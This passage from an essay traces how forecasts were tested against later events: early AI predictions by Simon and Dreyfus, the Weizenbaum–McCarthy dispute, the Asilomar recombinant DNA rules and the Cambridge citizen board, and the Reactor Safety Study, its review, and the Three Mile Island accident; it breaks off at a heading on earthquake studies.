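Lighthill was right that the methods of the early 1970s were achieving less than their inventors had promised, as McCarthy partly admitted. Lighthill's rule for which research deserved funding looks worse, because today's general-purpose AI systems came largely from research into learning and language that was neither a specific application nor a model of the brain. That research is close to the category that McCarthy said Lighthill had left out. A committee that included AI researchers might have noticed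 the omission before the council acted, although it might also have protected its members' grants.

### The score in 1985 and in 2026

Simon's twenty years ran out in 1985 with machines nowhere near doing all human work. At that point Dreyfus looked far closer to the truth, because he had expected the researchers' methods to stall and they had. Simon had not lost confidence, though. Creative Computing (1983) reported him as saying that a system able to process symbols could think, given the right programming. His earlier chess forecast came true in 1997, thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion.

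But the same evidence also fit another explanation, that the researchers were right about what computers could do but wrong about how soon. It took another forty years to tell the two explanations apart. In *Alchemy and AI*, a set of university lecture slides, Wollowski (2024) revisited the four fields in which Dreyfus had seen stagnation. Wollowski judged that AI now outperformed people in game playing, translation and pattern recognition but still trailed them in problem solving, where AI systems have since proved major mathematical theorems. Simon's forecast has not fully come true, since "any work" includes physical work, but AI has come much closer to fulfilling it than Dreyfus thought a digital computer could.

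The machines succeeded in two ways. Deep Blue won at chess mainly by counting out possible moves on hardware vastly larger than anything available in 1965, which supports Papert's point about size. Neural networks succeeded at translation, image recognition and go. These programs learn from examples by adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers, and nobody gives them explicit rules for recognising a face. A network that rates a go position without playing out every possibility does something like what Dreyfus's chess player did on noticing the rook.

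Dreyfus's claim about methods has held up well, better than his claim about machines. He argued that everyday skill is not a hidden set of rules, so programmers would not reproduce it by writing the rules down. McCarthy disagreed. He thought brains explicitly represent knowledge and reason about it, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *John McCarthy* (2024), and he wanted computers to do the same. The most capable systems of 2026 acquired most of their abilities by other means.

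Dreyfus was wrong to claim that digital computers could not do these things at all. He had considered the approach that eventually worked, and accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate any physical system that processes information, including a brain. But he dismissed the idea because nobody knew the brain's equations and solving even the simplest would take far too long. Neural networks avoid this obstacle by using crude models of brain cells and enormous amounts of computation. So his mistake was partly about quantity, as Papert had said.

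He also claimed that a boundary exists, "near or far off", but he gave no location or date, so the claim cannot be judged right or wrong. Papert considered such claims either too vague to assess or trivially true, since people have limits too.

Dreyfus's defenders can reply that neural networks prove him right. In a later essay, Hubert Dreyfus and his brother divided AI into two schools, one that treated the mind as a manipulator of symbols and one that simulated networks of neurons. The 1965 paper had attacked only the first. It also quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon, who imagined a computer that would work with patterns and "vague similarities" and whose individual parts would have no easily described function, which is a fair description of a neural network. But Dreyfus expected a new kind of machine, and neural networks run as programs on digital computers. In the article that was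 in press when he lost at chess, he wrote that he did mean digital computers. The defence works only if readers replace "digital computers" with "programs made of explicit rules", a change that fits his reasoning better than his conclusion.

Another reply is that machines perform these tasks without understanding them or caring about the result. This may be true, but Dreyfus did not make that claim in the 1965 paper. He criticised other philosophers there for debating whether robots could fall in love or be conscious. He wrote that the reasonable question was how far a digital computer could show simple intelligent behaviour, such as playing games, reading sentences and recognising patterns.

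### Weizenbaum and McCarthy on what computers ought to do

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, doubted that computers could ever match the full range of human abilities, but his main objection to AI was moral. In the mid-1960s he wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist. He was shocked when people asked to talk to it in private and therapists proposed using such programs on patients, according to the University of St Andrews' *Joseph Weizenbaum*. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that computers ought not to do certain tasks.

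The Stanford computer scientist Bruce Buchanan summarized the book's argument in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). By his account, Weizenbaum held that it is wrong to treat people as less than whole persons, and that computers can never fully understand human problems because some human experience cannot be put into language. Weizenbaum's conclusion, in this summary, was that people should not hand computers tasks that require understanding and empathy.

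McCarthy wrote a hostile review of Weizenbaum's book. In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), Weizenbaum complained that McCarthy had attributed the book to "new left" politics and to a struggle over jobs at MIT. He also denied having said that computers could never reason as well as people. In the book, he wrote that he saw "no way to put a bound on the degree of intelligence" a computer might reach. He thought its intelligence would still be alien to human affairs because it would not have grown up among people.

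Their real disagreement was about therapy. McCarthy saw no objection to a computer therapist if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cured" some disorders, and that patients treated by a machine would come to see themselves as objects. Researchers could study whether machine therapy has that effect, but whether a cure would justify the harm is a question of values that better computers could not settle. Eugenia Kuyda and Andrew Huberman later disagreed over a similar question about companion chatbots.

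The argument did little to change McCarthy's mind. Weizenbaum (1976) wrote in September to Buchanan, who was preparing to publish three Stanford reviews of the book together, that McCarthy seemed unwilling to alter his review. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg had revised his, apparently in part because of Weizenbaum's comments. The archived text of Lederberg's *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* describes the book as a mixture of "well-reasoned analysis and passionate pleading".

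Buchanan's own objection was that Weizenbaum's principles were hard to apply. Elections, for example, treat voters as anonymous units without controversy. He thought the danger lay in managers and doctors who followed programs they did not understand, and he wanted programs that could explain their reasoning. He was most troubled by Weizenbaum's suggestion that scientists might stop dangerous research without justifying the decision. He asked how the public and its representatives could make informed choices if scientists gave no reasons. The example at issue was recombinant DNA, the new technique for joining genes from different organisms, which Weizenbaum had attacked that summer in a letter to the journal *Science*.

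## How was the dispute over recombinant DNA settled, and was the danger judged correctly?

Weizenbaum's letter was part of a dispute that biologists had started themselves. In the early 1970s they learned to join genes from different species, and some feared this might make a common bacterium dangerous. They paused part of the research, met to agree on safety rules and then resumed it. A citizen board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, later examined the same danger and reached almost the same conclusion. Experiments and fifty years of laboratory work have since tested the main fear.

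### What biologists feared

In 1972 researchers isolated an enzyme that cuts DNA at a particular sequence and leaves "sticky" ends, so any two pieces cut with it will join. Biologists could use the enzyme to insert an animal gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, and put the plasmid into a bacterium, which would copy the gene whenever it divided. The usual bacterium was *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), which lives in the human gut. Many laboratories used a strain called K-12, which came from a Stanford hospital patient in the 1920s.

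The first alarm came before that enzyme was available. In 1971 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned Berg to object to putting such genes into a bacterium that lives in people. Berg asked other scientists' opinions and postponed that part of the work indefinitely.

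For an accident to become an epidemic, four things would have had to happen:

- A bacterium with a new gene leaves the laboratory, perhaps in the gut of a worker who swallowed some.
- It survives outside, or passes the gene to a hardier bacterium.
- The gene works in its new host and produces something harmful, such as a toxin or a tumour virus.
- The altered organism spreads from person to person.

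If each of the four events had a 50% chance once the one before it had occurred, the whole chain would have a 6% chance. If each had a 1% chance, the whole chain would have a one in 100 million chance. Nobody had the data to say which was closer to the truth. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), a letter to the journal *Science*, Berg and ten colleagues admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

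### From the pause to the Asilomar conference

The letter grew out of a conference in June 1973, where Herbert Boyer described joining two plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and it turned to Berg. His committee asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new kinds of antibiotic resistance, and experiments that would link DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viruses. The request had no legal force, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed it.

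The committee also called for an international meeting, which took place at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. About 150 people attended, some 60 of them from outside the United States. Berg made the final choice of participants, most of whom were molecular biologists. David Baltimore of MIT told them at the start that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

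The participants disagreed for three days. One working group proposed strict and detailed rules for plasmids. A group on animal viruses thought the existing rules for tumour viruses would be enough for most experiments, though one member, Andrew Lewis, dissented and wanted safer carriers for the DNA first. Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in gut infections, asked the plasmid group whether they had handled bacteria that cause epidemics, and they conceded that they had little such experience. Anderson and a colleague presented evidence that K-12 seldom passes plasmids to other gut bacteria. But Roy Curtiss and Stanley Falkow, who were also experts on bacteria, were among the most cautious participants.

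On the third evening a panel of lawyers explained how courts might hold scientists liable for accidents. By Fredrickson's account, this strengthened the scientists' resolve to settle the matter themselves. The organisers wrote a draft overnight, and the next day the participants approved it with four or five votes against. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, voted against it, though he had signed the call for a pause.

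Under the agreement, the strength of containment was to match the estimated risk, a principle the organisers set out in the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. Containment could be physical, such as a sealed room, or biological, which meant using bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, had championed biological containment.

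| Estimated risk | Typical experiment | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, access for staff only, safety cabinets |
| Moderate | Putting animal virus DNA or random pieces of mammal DNA into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in, weakened bacteria |
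| High | Work that could create a severe danger to staff or the public | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of all waste, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |
| Too high for now | Cloning DNA from highly dangerous germs, or toxin genes | Postponement |

The participants called their early estimates of the risks intuitive and expected to revise them in either direction. They also listed what they did not know, beginning with how long laboratory bacteria survive outside the lab.

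The new advisory committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted the statement as interim rules the day after the conference ended. The full NIH guidelines followed on 23 June 1976. They defined four levels of physical containment, from P1 to P4, and a separate scale for weakened bacteria. Bacteria qualified for the second level of that scale, EK2, only if tests showed that no more than about one cell in 100 million would preserve the foreign DNA under natural conditions. Some other federal agencies adopted the guidelines, but Congress never passed a law extending them to private companies.

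### Who was outside the room

Asilomar lacked several kinds of people who might have asked different questions. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant who voted against the statement, regretted that there were no ecologists with a global point of view. Ecologists were later much warier of modified crops than molecular biologists were, so their presence might have changed the discussion. Young scientists attended, but Brenner recalled that they kept very quiet.

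No one from Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists that had grown out of protests against the Vietnam War, attended the Asilomar meeting. The group sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the work wisely on their own and that the pause should continue until the public had a say. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) quotes Brenner's recollection that most participants read the letter and threw it away. Jonathan King, a member of the group, thought that sending one left-wing critic to a meeting of 150 people would have been a "set-up".

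The organisers also kept two subjects off the agenda. Baltimore said in his opening remarks that the technique might be the most powerful ever for biological warfare, but that the meeting was not designed to discuss that use. The working group on plasmids had drafted a call for a treaty against altering microbes for military purposes, but the organisers left it out of their statement. When participants asked for a declaration that some experiments should never take place, Baltimore explained that others considered this a philosophical question about the right to free inquiry. As a compromise, Berg proposed saying that some experiments should not go ahead with the containment available "today", which left open whether better containment would make them acceptable.

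Robert Sinsheimer, head of the biology division at the California Institute of Technology, did attend and was one of the more cautious participants. He later objected that evolution had kept the genes of bacteria largely separate from those of higher organisms, and that people could not foresee the consequences of breaking down that barrier. A speaker in The Harvard Crimson's *Should Recombinant DNA Work End* (1976) made a similar complaint about handing "three billion years of evolution" to scientists eager to experiment. This objection also applies to successful experiments and to products released on purpose, so better containment does not answer it.

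The factual part of Sinsheimer's argument has weakened, because by the late 1970s biologists had growing evidence that bacteria in nature sometimes form the same kinds of combinations. Whether scientists should have the power to redesign living things is a question of values, which such evidence cannot settle.

### Did self-regulation serve the scientists?

Two historians of the dispute argue that leaving these subjects out suited the meeting's organizers. Susan Wright listened to tapes of the final session and heard Berg and Baltimore firmly resist attempts to ban some experiments outright. In her account, molecular biologists avoided tighter outside control, and Congress's failure to regulate private research was the most important political decision of the period. Sheldon Krimsky, who served on the Cambridge citizen board before writing his history, stressed that the question had narrowed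 to how to prevent laboratory accidents, which made molecular biologists the natural people to resolve it.

Some evidence supports this view. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers at the conference, told Michigan Public (2025) that concern about danger prompted the meeting, but that participants were mostly excited about the work ahead. The lawyers' warnings about liability also gave the scientists a reason to act before anyone else did.

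But the rules burdened the scientists who wrote them, and many prominent biologists thought they went too far. The Danish immunologist Niels Jerne accepted a place on the organising committee but never took part, and a colleague recalled that he considered the whole enterprise wrong. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, Watson came to regret supporting the pause and campaigned for years against legislation. The organisers were probably trying both to protect the public and to keep control of their field. Those aims conflicted mainly over questions that laboratory safeguards could not resolve, which the organisers left out.

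### The Cambridge citizen board

In 1976 Harvard planned a P3 laboratory for recombinant DNA research in the middle of Cambridge, and some of its biologists objected. After a local newspaper reported the argument, the city's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who enjoyed fighting the university, called public hearings. The city council voted 5–4 for a three-month pause on P3 and P4 research, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, and created a review board. The pause eventually lasted about seven months.

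The city manager, James Sullivan, had to decide who should serve on the board. In a letter to the council, Sullivan (1976) explained why he had rejected two obvious designs. He thought a board of supporters, opponents and neutral members would become a contest for the neutral votes. He also decided against a board of biologists, because the dispute had begun among scientists and he doubted he could find a knowledgeable scientist without a settled opinion.

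He chose local residents instead. They included a nurse, a hospital secretary who was also a nun, a structural engineer, a former mayor, a neighbourhood activist and Krimsky, who taught at Tufts University. One member was a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases, so the board had relevant knowledge, but no member's career depended on the research.

The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports that the members heard about 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. In January 1977 they unanimously recommended that P3 research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some additions. The council voted nine to none on 7 February to write their proposals into law, with even Vellucci in favour.

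The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) shows what the board added. All P3 experiments had to use bacteria weakened to at least the EK2 level, and the city banned experiments the NIH considered more dangerous. Laboratories had to test the resulting organisms for resistance to common antibiotics, train all staff, try to check whether the bacteria were surviving in workers' guts, and report unusual illnesses. Each university's safety committee needed a technician and an unaffiliated member of the community. A new city committee could visit laboratories, and violations carried a fine of $200 a day and possible closure.

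The board and the Asilomar participants reached similar conclusions from different starting points. The scientists assumed that most of the research should continue and asked how to make it safe. The board asked whether the research might harm people living nearby, and wanted proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt". In *Asilomar Goes Underground*, Scheffler (2025) quotes the board's claim that its members felt no "empathy factor", meaning they did not worry about universities losing grants or staff. The scientists relied mainly on the design of laboratories and microbes. The board accepted these measures and added checks on whether people followed the rules.

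Its members declared the philosophical issues outside their remit, much as the organisers of Asilomar had done. Like the scientists, they therefore did not address whether anyone should redesign living things. They also did not deal with weapons.

Opponents accepted the process more readily than they had accepted Asilomar. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who had fought the research, and Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who supported it, both praised the board's sober judgement in The Harvard Crimson. Their praise shows that the board was fair, but whether it was right about the danger depends on what happened to the bacteria.

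### What tested the fear

In June 1977, specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that K-12, a laboratory strain of E. coli, could not become an epidemic germ under normal circumstances. Later tests supported this conclusion. K-12 did not settle in normal human or animal guts, and unmodified bacteria usually outcompeted their modified relatives.

Also in 1977, two scientists who had attended Asilomar, Richard Roberts and Philip Sharp, separately discovered that noncoding stretches of DNA interrupt many animal genes. Animal cells cut these stretches out before making a protein, but bacteria generally can't. A random piece of mammal DNA, which Asilomar had placed in the moderate-risk category, is therefore unlikely to make a working protein in *E. coli*.

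Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and colleagues at the NIH published the most direct experiment in 1979. It used polyoma, a virus that infects mice. A tiny dose is enough to infect a mouse and leave antibodies in its blood, so mice were sensitive detectors. The team inserted the complete viral DNA into plasmids and into a virus that infects bacteria, and grew both in *E. coli*. They fed some mice live bacteria that carried the viral DNA, injected others with various preparations, and looked for antibodies. In 1974, Berg's committee had asked scientists to put off this type of experiment, and the team worked under the strictest containment.

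None of the mice that ate the bacteria became infected. Some injections caused infection when the preparation contained two copies of the viral DNA joined end to end, which allows a complete copy to break free. Even then, the material was far less infectious than the virus. The researchers concluded that putting a virus's genes into K-12 made them much less dangerous.

Critics answered that the injections had created a new route of infection, however inefficient, and that results from one mouse virus could not be applied to every gene. The polyoma results reveal little about the risk from a bacterium that makes a toxin or hormone inside the gut. Still, polyoma was a demanding test because it spreads so easily in mice, and mice that swallowed bacteria carrying its DNA were not infected.

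The NIH first loosened its rules substantially in December 1978, before the polyoma results were published, and further revisions followed about every three months. Wright has argued that officials and scientists moved faster than the evidence justified. In her account, the public summary of the Falmouth meeting stressed agreement that K-12 would not start an epidemic, but some participants still worried that genes could pass to hardier bacteria or harm a laboratory worker.

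The longest test of the danger is the record of the experiments themselves. If laboratories had carried out only a million of them without starting an epidemic, the chance of an epidemic per experiment would be unlikely to exceed about three in a million. This argument is much stronger than the one from a century without an AI catastrophe, because each experiment is a separate trial. But the early experiments took place under containment, so their safety does not show that containment was unnecessary. A few unexplained illnesses among laboratory workers would also be much harder to notice than an epidemic.

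### Poor calibration or sensible caution?

Berg's committee claimed in 1974 that nobody could yet rule the danger out, which was true. The feared accident has not happened, but the committee gave no probability, so this doesn't show that its warning was badly calibrated. The Asilomar statement went further and said that many of the hazards might turn out to be "less serious and/or less probable" than suspected at the time, and they did.

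The seven-month pause also cost little compared with the epidemic it might have prevented. Suppose that the pause cost the equivalent of $100 million and that an epidemic would have cost $1 trillion. The pause was then worthwhile if it reduced the chance of an epidemic by more than one in 10,000. So little was known about each step that could lead to an epidemic that a reduction that large was plausible. Postponing experiments until the following year was also easier to undo than releasing a bacterium, which nobody could recall once it had spread.

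New evidence weakened the case for the rules, while the rules increasingly hindered research. Baltimore complained to MIT's provost that Cambridge forbade experiments the NIH allowed. The Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert, who feared delays under the city's regulations, took crucial gene-cloning work to Porton Down, the British biological warfare laboratories. The first substantial loosening of the rules came more than three years after Asilomar. That seems somewhat slow, given what the Falmouth meeting had concluded in 1977, but the scientists had designed the agreement to be revised, and they eventually revised it.

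Fredrickson, who directed the NIH when it issued the guidelines, thinks that nobody should judge Asilomar by the later absence of accidents, since its participants could not have known there would be none. He is right if the question is whether they acted reasonably. But learning which forums assess danger well also requires comparing their estimates with what happened. The molecular biologists and the citizen board both judged the risk of accidents well, since each allowed the work under safeguards that proved more than adequate.

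The Asilomar conference's serious mistake was to exclude deliberate misuse from discussion. The Soviet Union had begun a programme to develop biological weapons with recombinant DNA before the conference met, and Cobb reports that it succeeded in applying the technique. At the end of the final session, a Soviet delegate said that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force a month later, and by 1980 its members had agreed that it covered the new methods, but it did not stop the Soviet programme. A discussion at Asilomar might not have stopped it either, but without one, the best-known assessment of the technique omitted its most dangerous use. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who took part in the early research, told The Harvard Crimson that the Cambridge debate also left out deliberate misuse.

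### How the settlement lasted

Nationally, the argument faded as the NIH relaxed its guidelines, but Scheffler shows that it continued in the towns around Boston. When the company Biogen wanted to open a laboratory in Cambridge in 1980, it found that a 1978 ordinance had accidentally repealed the city's rules, and it helped to revive them. Its managers preferred Cambridge, with strict rules they understood, to neighbouring towns where residents might still demand a ban. One of them noted that in Cambridge the battle had already been fought.

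The city passed a revised ordinance in 1981, and by 2024 ninety communities in the Boston area had rules of their own. Vellucci voted against the revision, but Biogen's taxes and jobs soon won him over. The rules lasted partly because they had become useful to the industry, so their survival is only weak evidence that they matched the danger.

In February 2025 scientists and others, including 60 younger "next-generation leaders", met at Asilomar again for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference. The agenda now included weapons, along with artificial intelligence, synthetic cells and the release of modified organisms, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*. Inf'OGM, a French group that monitors genetically modified organisms, pointed out that the meeting produced no joint statement. Instead, participants drafted proposals called "entreaties", which each person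 could sign or not. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* reports that 27 entreaties are now public.

The 1975 Asilomar meeting could end in a vote because its organisers had limited it to the safety of a few kinds of experiment and invited mostly people who wanted to do them. A broader meeting would have been more likely to notice a danger such as weapons, but less likely to agree on what to do. Biologists have since disagreed much more sharply about research that makes dangerous viruses easier to transmit. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argued that Asilomar's real legacy was the idea that scientists should govern themselves, rather than any particular rule. The rules were easier to correct than this idea, because experiments could show where they were too strict.

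## What corrected the estimates of reactor accidents and earthquake danger?

Biologists could test their fears about recombinant DNA by feeding modified bacteria to mice, but nuclear engineers had no comparable experiment for a meltdown. So in 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission set out to calculate how often one would happen. An expert review, an accident and decades of operating experience have since corrected parts of that calculation. In the 1980s two studies of earthquake danger at nuclear plants gave conflicting results, and the search for the cause led to a procedure for consulting experts that several countries now use.

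### How the Reactor Safety Study reached its estimate

In 1957 the commission relied on a poll of experts, who put the chance of a major accident at roughly one in a million per reactor per year. Such an accident could kill 3,400 people, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, and the commission admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact probability.

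The new study took three years, 60 people and about $4 million. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over reactor regulation in January 1975, published the final version that October. Engineers still call it WASH-1400, after its document number.

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) concentrated on core melts, because only molten fuel could release large amounts of radioactivity. Fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, since the fragments of split uranium atoms continue to decay, and it melts if cooling fails for long enough. No commercial reactor of the American type had had a core melt in about 200 reactor-years of operation (one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), so the engineers estimated the chance of one from data on how often pumps, pipes and valves failed and how often operators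 made mistakes. They combined these data using two kinds of diagram.

An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safety system depending on whether it works or fails. A fault tree works backwards from the failure of one system to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. The fault trees supply the probabilities for the branches of the event trees.

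As an example with invented numbers, suppose that emergency cooling has two pumps, either of which is enough, and that both need the same power supply. Each pump fails 1 time in 100 and the power supply 1 time in 1,000. Cooling fails if both pumps fail (1/100 × 1/100 = 0.0001) or if the power fails (0.001), a total chance of about 0.0011. A plant that shuts down suddenly without a leak has several other ways to remove heat, so the chance that all of them fail is much smaller.

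| What goes wrong first | Times per year | Chance that cooling then fails | Core melts per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large pipe break | 0.001 | 0.0011 | 0.0000011 |
| Small leak | 0.02 | 0.0011 | 0.000022 |
| Sudden shutdown without a leak | 5 | 0.000005 | 0.000025 |
| Total | | | 0.000048, or about 1 in 21,000 |

The real study screened thousands of such paths and estimated about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. With the 100 reactors that the NRC expected by about 1980, that meant a 1 in 200 chance of a melt each year. The study said its accident probabilities could be off by a factor of about five either way, a range of 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year.

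By this account, most meltdowns would kill nobody, because the building around the reactor would hold back most of the radioactivity. To find out how bad the others could be, the team calculated the effects of 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather and nearby population. It concluded that 100 reactors would cause an accident with 1,000 or more early deaths about once in a million years, the same rate it gave for a meteorite strike that deadly. The executive summary compared this figure with the much higher rates for air crashes, fires and earthquakes. According to the NRC's own short history, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), some officials had wanted to use fault trees to prove that reactors were safe, and the summary presented the low probabilities with more confidence than the limited data justified.

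### What the Lewis review kept and rejected

Critics attacked the calculations, including the Union of Concerned Scientists in *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977). Morris Udall, who chaired a House committee that dealt with nuclear regulation, wrote to the NRC about his misgivings. In July 1977 the NRC appointed seven reviewers under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, choosing them for their technical expertise and wide range of views. They included Walter Loewenstein of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the power industry's research body, and Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who doubted some of the industry's assurances. The group spent a year studying the calculations and hearing from regulators, companies and critics.

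In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978), Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues judged the method sound and urged the NRC to use it more. They could not tell whether the estimate of core melts was too high or too low. But they were certain that the study had understated its uncertainty, by an amount they could not determine.

Some of the study's assumptions made reactors look more dangerous than they were. For example, it did not account for operators' ability to improvise. In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama started a fire while using a candle to check for air leaks. The fire burned through control cables and disabled much of the emergency cooling, but the staff found other ways to keep the fuel under water.

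Other assumptions made reactors look too safe. The most important assumption concerned common-cause failures, in which one event disables several devices that engineers had counted as independent. If one pump failure in ten in the example above comes from something that stops both pumps, such as a fire or a repeated maintenance mistake, both pumps fail together about once in 1,000 occasions instead of once in 10,000. The total risk then rises from 1 in 21,000 to about 1 in 14,500. The study had too little data to know what share of failures had a common cause.

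Lewis and colleagues also pointed out that nobody can prove a tree complete. Analysts can only try to show that whatever they have left out adds little risk, and the reviewers were not convinced that fires and earthquakes were as unimportant as the study had concluded. Later work supported them. In its successor study, finished in 1990, the NRC re-examined Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, one of the two plants that Rasmussen's team had analysed in detail, and found that fires there were about four times as likely to damage the core as failures inside the cooling systems.

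In a footnote, von Hippel also questioned whether the method could ever give high confidence that the chance of a melt was far below the limit set by experience. The 200 reactor-years without a melt by 1975 could only rule out rates above about 1 in 70, so the estimate of 1 in 20,000 depended on the trees.

The reviewers criticized the presentation most harshly. They found the calculations too hard to follow for outsiders to check properly, and they thought the executive summary described the report poorly. The NRC accepted these findings on 18 January 1979. In a statement its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979), the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable. It told its staff to send a copy of the review with every copy of the study. It kept the method for tasks that depend less on absolute numbers, such as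 comparing two designs or deciding which faults to study first.

The industry's analysts disputed the review but conceded its main point, that the study's error bars were too small. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's estimate was most likely 12 times too high and at worst four times too low, and found the error bars 13 times too small.

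### Three Mile Island and Perrow's argument

Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its normal supply of cooling water and shut down. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure, as designed, but then stuck open. A light in the control room went out, which suggested that the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. Water escaped for more than two hours. The operators believed that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the fuel melted. The containment building held, and little radioactivity reached the public.

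The accident combined a sudden shutdown, a small leak and human error. The 1975 study had ranked all three as important contributors to the risk, and six months before the accident Lewis and colleagues had criticised the NRC for neglecting them in its research and rules.

The accident is weaker evidence about the estimated rate. American reactors had run for roughly 400 reactor-years by then, so a rate of 1 melt in 20,000 reactor-years implied about a 1 in 50 chance of a melt in that time. At the top of the study's range, 1 in 4,000, the chance was about 1 in 10. If the industry's analysts were right that the true rate was a twelfth of the estimate, the chance was 1 in 600.

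The sociologist Charles Perrow concluded in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that better arithmetic would not solve the problem. Some technologies are complex, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see. Some are also tightly coupled, meaning that they have so little slack that one failure leads to the next before anyone can work out what is happening. Perrow argued that when a system has both properties, some small failures will eventually combine into an accident that nobody foresaw. He called such accidents normal because they follow from the nature of the system, however rare they are. Extra safety devices may not help, because each one adds new connections. Fault trees miss these accidents because they can include only the combinations that analysts think of.

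Engineers had part of an answer to Perrow before he wrote. The 1975 study argued that analysts do not need to foresee every sequence of failures, because radioactivity collects in only a few places in a plant and there are only a few physical ways to melt the fuel. Whatever the sequence of failures at Three Mile Island, the fuel melted because it lost its cooling, and the study's event trees included loss of cooling. Since then, analysts have added common-cause failures and operators' misunderstandings to their models. They can also cite Browns Ferry, where people saved a plant from a combination of failures that its designers had not expected.

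Perrow's supporters can reply that it is easy to add the right branch to a tree after an accident. Three Mile Island partly supports each side. Its causes were all known beforehand. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck and operators had made the same mistake, without damage to the fuel. This suggests that a more attentive regulator could have prevented the accident. But the regulator had the trees and did not prevent it, and Perrow was right that a list of possible failures protects nobody unless the people running the plant can recognise one as it happens.

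One chapter of his book also predicted that more accidents like Three Mile Island would come soon. The Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded two years later, but the United States has had no core melt since 1979. At the early rate of one melt in about 400 reactor-years, American reactors would have had about 11 more. Either the changes made after Three Mile Island worked or the accident had come unusually early.

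### The estimate against the record

Five large power reactors have suffered severe core melts: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. The world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so the 1975 estimate can be compared with what happened, although the result depends on what one counts.

| What to count | Number | Reactor-years (rounded) | Rate |
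|---|---|---|---|
| Melted reactors, worldwide | 5 | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Accidents, worldwide | 3 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 |
| Accidents at the types of reactor the study covered | 2 | 15,000 | 1 in 7,500 |
| Accidents in the United States | 1 | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |

These rates are about three to five times the study's central estimate and close to the pessimistic end of its range. Three accidents are too few to fix the rate precisely, and a true worldwide rate between about 1 in 2,300 and 1 in 32,000 would be compatible with them. The record is therefore consistent with the figure of 1 in 20,000, but it is strong evidence against the industry's view that this was 12 times too high. If the true rate were 1 in 240,000, as that view implies, the chance of two or more accidents in 15,000 reactor-years would be about 1 in 500.

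The comparison is rough, partly because it mixes different machines. The study covered American reactors that use ordinary water both to cool the fuel and to sustain the chain reaction. Chernobyl's reactor used graphite to sustain the reaction, had no strong building around it like those around American reactors, and exploded during a test for which its staff had disabled safety systems. The three Fukushima reactors were of an American design, but a single tsunami flooded the backup power of all three, so they do not count as independent trials. The table also leaves out small fuel melts at some older gas-cooled reactors, such as those at Saint-Laurent in France. Plants have changed too, and an average over sixty years hides any improvement.

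A fault tree describes the Fukushima accident better than Perrow's theory does. One flood disabled many devices at once, a common-cause failure of the kind the 1978 reviewers had specifically warned about. The mistake was in the estimate of how high the sea could rise. Engineers depend on earth scientists for such estimates, which had caused a separate dispute in the United States.

### Two earthquake studies that disagreed

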